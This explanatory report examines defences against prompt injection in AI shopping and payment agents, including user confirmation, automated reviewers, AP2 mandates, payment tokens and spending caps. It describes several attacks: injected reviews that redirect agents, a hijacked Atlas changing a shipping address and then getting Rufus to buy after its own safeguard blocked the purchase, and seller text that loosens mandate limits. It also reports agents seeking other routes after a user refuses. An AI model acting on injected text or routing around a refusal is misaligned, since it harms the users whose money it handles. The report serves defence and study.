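| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

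Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, that arrangement did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Both fuller prompts also took more effort. Spending half a minute on one payment is reasonable, but few people would do it for every click.

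Even with the best prompt, participants approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same number as with the plain log. The conditions also made attacks easier to catch, because half of all requests were harmful and participants had nothing to do except review them. Someone who has approved a hundred genuine purchases has much less reason to look closely at the next one.

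### How often users say yes

Before browsing agents existed, security researchers found that people stop reading prompts they see often. Hossain and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing phone apps, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. But a study of browser warnings found that their effectiveness depended heavily on their design, so people don't inevitably learn to ignore them.

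The largest figures on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. By comparison, users rejected 39% of the work plans Claude presented. Plans may be wrong more often, but the figure shows that the same users do object when they have something substantial to judge.

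Many users also turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, according to Anthropic. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 study participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. These people all use agents for technical work, and shoppers could behave differently.

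*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports involving agents that work with files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command such as `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do. Some reports had both problems.

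### Catching one dangerous request among many

A high approval rate can't show whether users would catch a dangerous request, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

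The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but the rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence that repeating confirmation prompts makes them less effective.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than someone spending their own money. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many shoppers would refuse a strange payment, though it's hard to see how either problem would produce the decline within a session.

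*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background, a group closer to ordinary shoppers. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance.

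The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach the group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action. Of the 148 improper actions that went ahead, users had personally approved 133.

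Fewer prompts did not make these users more careful. Yan compared the three designs only as wholes, so the reason is unclear. Users may find it hard to approve or refuse a whole category of actions in advance, because most people want their agent to make some payments and not others. The study's counts imply that the group asked to approve every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach. But the study involved no attacker, and more than a third of the actions were improper, far more than a real user would see.

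A developer can reduce prompts without asking users to write general rules. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary, such as particular files, instead of to everything a tool can do. When shopping, a user could let the agent add anything to the basket but still confirm every payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo an action, and give stronger warnings if they couldn't.

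### Watching the agent work

Some products have required the user to watch. ChatGPT agent had a Watch Mode that paused when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, and Atlas did something similar on financial sites. OpenAI has since replaced that agent mode with ChatGPT Work, according to Spur. Its cloud browser can keep running after the user closes their computer, so nobody needs to be watching until ChatGPT Work asks for something.

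Watch Mode could establish that someone was present, but not that they would notice an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. They gave 303 participants realistic tasks to do with an agent's help, such as choosing the best candidate for a position, and planted an attack in each of the nine scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a CV influenced the agent's recommendation. The participants didn't know the study was about security.

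Only 8.6% of participants noticed a problem, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had said they were confident they could recognise AI risks. In some scenarios, experts did worse than other people. These figures mainly measure whether people notice a problem unaided, so they are better evidence about watching an agent than about answering a specific question on a payment.

Li and colleagues also tested warnings, many of which increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people saw them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check. A payment prompt showing an unfamiliar recipient interrupts the user and gives them something easy to check, while a permanent banner saying that agents can make mistakes does neither.

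Supervision offers some protection. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had each participant complete eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, on pages designed to manipulate visitors. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort, a serious drawback in a product people use to save effort.

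### Letting a model approve instead

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic has a second model review each action and block those that look dangerous. This automated check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and it did not become less effective over a long session. Anthropic made it the default for many Claude Code users in August and announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps.

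Like Chrome's critic, the check in Claude Code receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the pages the agent has read. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, the full system still let 17% through. In most of those cases, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. On a marketplace, it might take a request to "sort out my order" as permission to change the delivery address.

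Anthropic also uses automatic screening in Claude in Chrome, which asks the user before certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. The screening model can use the latest screenshot of the page to predict what a click will do, but the screenshot could also expose the model to a review visible on the page.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test models against prompt injection, with and without automated review. The lab ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed 19.03% of the attacks with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Anthropic's latest models followed 0.09% without Anthropic's automated check and none with it, so the check had little to prevent. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and the test excluded the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

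Automated checks can handle routine actions so that users see fewer prompts, but payments still deserve a person's attention. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

### When Atlas asked Rufus

A confirmation can work as designed and still fail to prevent a harmful purchase. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* reported that researchers from the security firm Zenity presented more than 20 security problems in AI browsers and extensions at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. One demonstration used Atlas with a logged-in Amazon account.

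The user gave Atlas a harmless task, and a stranger's comment on the social network X redirected it. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how the agent went to Amazon, filled the cart and changed the shipping address to one the attacker chose. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase, but it then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. According to Gulf News, Rufus needed no manipulation.

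The safeguard applied when Atlas pressed the final button to buy, but not when it messaged another assistant that could buy. A marketplace may offer several ways to buy, including a checkout page, a chatbot, a WebMCP tool and a voice assistant. Checking only the agent's clicks leaves the others unprotected. The agent had also already changed the shipping address, which is itself a sensitive action.

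*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternatives after a user denies permission, a behavior that is useful when a file is missing but harmful when the user has just rejected a payment. A harness should therefore apply a refusal to the outcome, however the agent tries to reach it. If the user declines to buy a tablet, the agent shouldn't be able to ask anyone else to buy it.

The marketplace can protect every route to a payment by putting the confirmation check on the server that charges the card, since all routes pass through it. An agent's request looks the same as the customer's, so the server should ask for confirmation somewhere the agent can't respond, such as the customer's phone. The marketplace's own shopping assistant should have to pass the same check.

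CTech reported that some companies issued fixes while others considered the behaviour intended. Zenity told OpenAI about its findings in January. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now covered browsing in the newer ChatGPT app, but SecurityWeek described the findings as unpatched. Anthropic classified Zenity's reports about Claude in Chrome as "informative". Neither Gulf News nor SecurityWeek includes a reply from Amazon. Amazon had replaced the Rufus name with Alexa for Shopping in May, according to Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*, and it's unclear whether the new assistant would accept the same request from an agent.

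*Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) reports Zenity's claim that its attack on Claude in Chrome worked in the mode where Claude should ask before acting. In Zenity's experience, hard technical limits worked better than filters and confirmation requests. Perplexity, for example, stopped a theft of local files by removing its agent's access to them. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming findings, but its conclusion fits the difference between triggers in code and triggers that rely on a model.

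### From 1% to 0.43%

A simple calculation shows how these weaknesses combine. Let h be the share of exposures to an injection in which the agent tries to carry out the attacker's action, s the share of those attempts that produce a prompt, and r the share of bad requests that the user refuses. The share of exposures that end in harm is

harm = h × (1 − s × r)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an injected review hijacks the agent in 1% of exposures, a confirmation prompt appears in 95% of those cases, and users refuse 60% of the harmful requests. In 100,000 exposures, there would be 1,000 hijacks. The agent would act without asking in 50 of them, and users would approve another 380, for a total of 430 harmful actions, or 0.43% of exposures.

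Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Assumption | Exposures that end in harm |
|---|---|
| No confirmation | 1.00% |
| The figures above | 0.43% |
| A prompt always appears | 0.40% |
| Users refuse 80% of bad requests | 0.24% |
| Users refuse 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did | 0.87% |
| A fifth of hijacks use a route with no prompt | 0.54% |

With these figures, getting more users to refuse helps far more than catching the last 5% of cases that produce no prompt. But the calculation assumes those cases are accidental. An attacker who finds a reliable way to avoid the prompt can use it every time, so s is close to zero for that attacker, even if its average in a developer's tests is high.

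Users are also likely to refuse a smaller share of harmful requests in practice than in studies where a third or a half of the requests were harmful. Suppose one shopping task in a thousand involves an injected review, the review hijacks the agent 1% of the time, and each task ends with one payment prompt. Only about one prompt in 100,000 would be harmful. Someone who shops this way every day could go a lifetime without seeing one, so they would have little practice at refusing.

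## How can a payment be tied to what the user approved?

A shop, bank or card network can refuse a payment that differs from what the user approved, even if an attacker fully controls the agent. These checks work well against a wrong recipient or amount, but they often miss a wrong delivery address. They also can't detect when a seller's false claim led the agent to choose a more expensive product.

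### Asking for proof again

Many sites ask logged-in users for a password or code again before they make a payment or change their email address, password or saved payees. This re-authentication stops a hijacked agent only if the agent can't supply the proof itself. In Brave's attack on Comet, the agent fetched a one-time code from the user's Gmail, so an emailed code gives no protection if the agent can open the inbox. Texted codes have the same weakness if the computer mirrors the user's phone messages, as do passwords that the browser fills in. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* still lists email verification among the checks a shop can require of agents that no card network has certified.

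A passkey is harder for an agent to use. It is a cryptographic key that the user's device uses only after a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. An agent can trigger the request but can't provide the fingerprint. Approval in a bank's phone app works too, as long as the agent doesn't control the phone.

The marketplace should confirm a change of email address through a channel the user set up earlier. A code sent to the new address proves only that somebody can read mail there, and in the lamp example that person is the reviewer.

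Re-authentication shows only that the user is present. Some sites then treat the session as verified for several minutes. If the user touches the fingerprint reader to pay for a lamp, the agent could use the remaining time to change the account's email address. The site should require re-authentication for each sensitive action and accept it for that action alone.

### The EU rule on amount and payee

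European banks already have to tie many payments to what the user approved. Article 97 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires "strong customer authentication" when someone logs in to their payment account online, starts an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The user must give at least two independent proofs from three categories: something they know, something they have and something they are. For remote payments, the bank must also link the authentication to a specific amount and payee, which is known as dynamic linking.

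Article 5 of the accompanying technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, sets out what this means:

1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code it generates is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

If the user approves a €38 payment to the marketplace, a hijacked agent can't use the same code to send €5,000 to someone else. The agent can ask for a new code, but then the user sees the new amount and payee.

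Under the rule's exemptions, a bank may skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €30, as long as the exempted payments since the last authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. It may also skip it for payees the user has listed as trusted, although adding a payee to that list requires strong authentication. A payment for a cheap lamp could therefore go through without any code.

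Dynamic linking doesn't cover what the user is buying or where it will be sent. The directive applies to payment providers, not ordinary shops, so it doesn't require a marketplace to protect a customer's email address.

### Signing the whole order

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, ties approval to the order as well as to the amount and payee. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports that AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore relies on signed records, called mandates, which other parties check with ordinary program code.

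When the user is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the purchase go roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed description of the order, called the checkout.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the company that provides the card or other means of payment. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anything in it changes.
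3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the user the mandates. The user approves them there, which produces the signatures.
4. The payment provider checks the payment mandate and issues a credential for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to that order.
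6. The shop and the processor return receipts.

If the agent adds a gift card after step 3, the hash no longer matches and the shop must refuse the order. If it adds the card before step 1, the signatures will be valid, and only the user can catch the problem at step 3. A bank can also require its own confirmation, which AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the user should give on a trusted surface, such as a banking app.

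Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol came out in April 2026 and was still current in documentation from late August. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the protocol's transfer to the alliance, an industry association known for login standards. The alliance is developing specifications for agents' purchases in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa.

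The August version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for connecting agents with shops, uses AP2 mandates only if both the shop and the agent's platform declare support for them. An agent that clicks "Pay" on an ordinary web page, with a card the shop has stored, creates no mandate.

### Approval in advance

Version 0.2 also covers purchases made while the user is away, such as shoes bought once their price falls below $100. The user signs "open" mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The shop and payment provider check both sets of mandates and refuse an order that breaks a limit.

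AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit, including the amount of one payment, a total budget, the allowed payees, the allowed cards and how often the agent may pay. For the lamp, two of them might be:

```
{ "type": "payment.amount_range",
  "currency": "USD", "max": 4000 },
{ "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
  "allowed": [{ "name": "Shop",
                "website": "https://shop.example" }] }
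```

The maximum is in cents, so 4000 means $40. The documentation defines the field as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, which could lead a developer to confuse cents with dollars and set a limit a hundred times too high.

Leaving out a limit is also risky. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as having no violations, so a mandate with no payee list lets the agent pay anyone. A $40 maximum limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to present an open mandate again until they have received a rejection for the previous attempt, but a hijacked agent can ignore this rule, so the payment provider has to enforce it. A short expiry also helps, and one of AP2's sample mandates lasts an hour.

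The biggest difference from approval on the spot is that the user approves limits without seeing the order. The agent drafts those limits, so text that hijacks the agent early enough can loosen them.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a camera purchase. The user wants one camera for no more than $50. The seller claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need headroom up to $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The seller's quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee, and the agent copies this into the mandate. Another part of the agent should have flagged this, but a change to its instructions has made it accept deviations that seem justified. The user sees the $80 ceiling described as checkout headroom, gets no warning and approves it. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

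The attack needs several weaknesses at once, and the researchers ran it on their own testbed, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. One simple remedy they propose is to have ordinary code on the trusted surface check the mandate before the user signs. The code should reject any maximum above the limit the user gave, and any mandate that lacks a payee list unless the user explicitly agreed to leave it out.

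### Limited tokens and certified agents

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol puts the limit into the means of payment. In the version they published in September 2025, a purchase in ChatGPT works as follows:

1. The user chooses an item and a card and confirms the order.
2. ChatGPT asks a payment company for a token that stands in for the card. The request names the shop, the checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time.
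3. ChatGPT passes the token to the shop, which never receives the card number from it.
4. The shop charges the token through its payment company, which should refuse a charge that exceeds the maximum, comes from another shop or arrives too late.

A stolen or misused token can therefore cost the user little more than the approved order. But the token limits only the charge. The items and delivery address are in the shop's checkout records, and if those are wrong, the payment will still go through. This design also relies on the user confirming each order, whereas AP2 has separate mandates for purchases approved in advance.

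The card networks Mastercard, Visa and American Express have started by identifying the agent, and each runs a programme that certifies agents. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, an agent certified by Mastercard or Visa sends the shop a signed token identifying the customer it works for. The token comes with a one-time number that must match the one in the signature on the agent's request, so nobody can copy the token into a different request. American Express, whose developer kit came out in April 2026, lets cardholders choose in its app which agents may act for them and review the purchases those agents intend to make.

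Certification lets a shop check whose agent it is dealing with, but not whether the agent is still following its user. A certified agent that obeys a malicious review keeps the same credentials. Mastercard nevertheless recommends a streamlined checkout for certified agents and extra checks for unverified ones, such as purchase limits and 3-D Secure, in which the cardholder's bank confirms the payment. This makes sense against stolen cards and anonymous bots, but prompt injection gives a shop as much reason to confirm an unusual order from a certified agent as from an unverified one.

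Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a signed record that links the customer's identity, the instructions given to the agent and the resulting transaction. They made it public in March 2026, and it is still at version 0.1. Louck and colleagues see it mainly as evidence for disputes, because a record of the outcome can't prevent the payment.

Mastercard also tells shops that agents can't use cards a customer has stored with the shop, even after logging in, because the issuer wouldn't be able to see that an agent made the purchase. A shop can apply this rule only to agents it recognises, and an agent working inside the user's own browser, as in the lamp example, may look just like the customer.

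### What security tests have found

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) reports the first published attack on AP2, which targeted version 0.1. The researchers built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description told the agent to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials. In ten other trials, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data and succeeded twice. The tests used only one task and one model, so they show little more than that the attacks can work.

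Louck and colleagues tested version 0.2 more thoroughly, using AP2's own sample software with Google's small Flash-Lite models. They put three kinds of text in product descriptions:

| What the seller's text did | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
| Told it to alter the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price | 56% | 50 |
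| Claimed that the cheaper product was unavailable and a dearer one had replaced it | 73.3% | 90 |

These results are for the most effective wording. Over three rounds of rewriting, the first attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90% on the same model. The third result comes from a newer model than the other two and counts the agent's recommendations, not completed purchases.

Mandates can't prevent the first attack because the agent looks up payment methods before any order exists. The payment provider can stop it by refusing requests about anyone except the logged-in customer. AP2's vendor accepted this as a moderate-severity bug, but the attack still worked when the researchers wrote their paper.

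The third attack makes a claim and contains no command, so training a model to ignore commands in product descriptions doesn't help much. Across 17 Google models, the attack succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of attempts. It succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 41.1% of attempts and against Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2%, which suggests that a model can learn to check such claims. Google's consumer assistant rejected one such sentence all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat, but acted on the same sentence in 12 of 12 trials when it appeared on a web page the assistant read.

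The researchers then applied two of AP2's limits to recorded results from a related set of attacks on 27 models:

| Effect of the attack | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went to the attacker | 634 | A payee list rejected all of them |
| Price rose from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum at the requested price rejected all of them |
| Extra item, with no change in the total | 597 | The same maximum accepted all of them |
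| Agent chose a dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous budget would not |

This is good evidence for payee lists and tight maximums, because the code that enforces them doesn't depend on a model. But AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets neither. The researchers also haven't yet tested the false-replacement claim in a live purchase on the sample agent that sets both.

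A-VIP, the paper's own addition to AP2, compares the final order with what the shop displayed, which catches the extra item. This check accepted all 68 orders in which the agent had only chosen a more expensive product, because nothing in them was inconsistent. A second rule requires the user's confirmation whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match, and it flagged all 68. It also interrupted all 16 honest purchases of a more expensive product for which the user had set no budget, but none of the eight with a budget.

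Louck and colleagues present a budget as a way to avoid needless prompts without losing protection. That claim is hard to accept for a more expensive product within the budget, because a rule that treats the budget as permission would not prompt the user about it. They are inconsistent on this point, since they write in one place that a stated budget removes the prompt and in another that the user must still confirm products under a generous budget. The rule also suits a request for ordinary batteries better than one for the best-reviewed lamp, which often isn't the cheapest.

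Aviv and colleagues looked for weaknesses across the whole protocol and listed 48 threats, eight of which they rated high in at least one type of deployment. One of the eight is a downgrade, in which a mismatch between two systems silently switches off AP2's checks and the purchase continues. A shop that requires mandates should therefore refuse an agent's order that arrives without one.

### Caps, delays and reversal

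Some useful limits need no new protocol. A user can give the agent a separate card with a small balance, and a bank can limit how much it may spend. If c is the most the agent can spend in one payment, n is the number of payments it makes before someone stops it, and B is the total it may spend, then the largest possible loss is

L = min(n × c, B)

If each payment is limited to $50 but total spending isn't limited, an agent could spend $5,000 in 100 payments. A $100 limit on total spending keeps the loss to $100 however many payments the agent makes. The bank's or card company's systems should enforce the limits, and changing them should require proof the agent can't supply.

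A list of allowed payees works well for rent and electricity bills, where the recipients rarely change. It's less useful for shopping because a marketplace often takes the payment itself. Allowing the marketplace therefore allows every seller on it, including one who has put instructions for AI agents in a listing.

For payees not yet on the list, a bank can hold the first payment for a day and notify the user. The delay only helps if the notice reaches someone who can cancel the payment. A hijacked agent with access to the user's mail could delete an email, so the notice should go to the phone. Similarly, when a user's email address changes, a marketplace can send a notice to the old address and the phone, then wait a day before using the new address for password resets. These delays will sometimes annoy honest users, particularly when a payment is urgent.

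Reversing a payment is the last resort. Cardholders can dispute a card payment through their bank, but a bank transfer is harder to recover once the recipient has moved the money. A cryptocurrency payment, like the one requested on the fake software page that Zscaler found, usually can't be reversed. Shops can cancel an order before they ship it, which is another reason to wait briefly before shipping to a customer's new address.

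Signed mandates may help either side in a dispute. They can prove that a shop charged more than the user approved, but if the buyer of the $80 camera disputed the charge, the shop could point to the buyer's valid signature on an $80 limit. AP2 leaves the rules for settling disputes to others. Mastercard warns that agents without a card network's credentials lack the purchase protection and dispute handling that come with certified ones.

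### Three attempts on the same user

Suppose a user wants a lamp for at most $40, and a hijacked agent tries three things. First, it sends $5,000 to a stranger, the sum in the PayPal text that Forcepoint found. Second, it buys a $38 lamp because the seller claims it has replaced a better-reviewed $24 one. Third, it buys the right lamp but has it delivered to the attacker. The table shows what each check should do, inferred from how the checks work.

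| Check | $5,000 to a stranger | Dearer lamp | Changed delivery address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to an inbox the agent can read | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Dynamic linking | User sees amount and payee | User sees amount and payee | Passes |
| Token for up to $40 at the marketplace | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
| AP2, approved on the spot | User sees amount and payee | User sees lamp and price | Stopped if changed after approval and part of the signed checkout |
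| AP2, approved in advance with a $40 maximum and a payee list | Stopped | Passes | Passes unless a limit covers the address |
| Total spending cap of $100 | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
| List of allowed payees | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
| One-day hold on new payees and addresses, with a notice on the phone | User can cancel | Passes | User can cancel |

The transfer is the easiest to stop because both the amount and the recipient are wrong. But tokens and mandates stop it only if the agent has to use them. If the user is logged in to a bank, the agent can fill in the transfer form on the bank's site, where only the bank's checks apply. A bank that shows the amount and recipient on the user's phone, and holds payments to new recipients, gives the user two chances to prevent the loss.

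The changed address gets past most checks because the amount and the payee still match what the user approved. AP2's payment mandate has no field for a delivery address. The signed checkout can include one, and changing it later would alter the hash. But this works only if the shop sends the lamp to the address in the checkout. If the shop looks up the customer's current address when it packs the parcel, the agent can change that address after the payment. Card companies' address check doesn't help either, because it compares the billing address with the bank's records. The marketplace should ask for a passkey before it ships to a new address, and show the address in the request.

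The more expensive lamp passes every automatic check in the table because the shop is genuine, the price matches the page and the total is within the limit. A user who approves the order on the spot sees an accurate description of the lamp, but has no reason to object without knowing about the $24 one. If the user finds out later, the shop's returns policy will probably help more than any signature.
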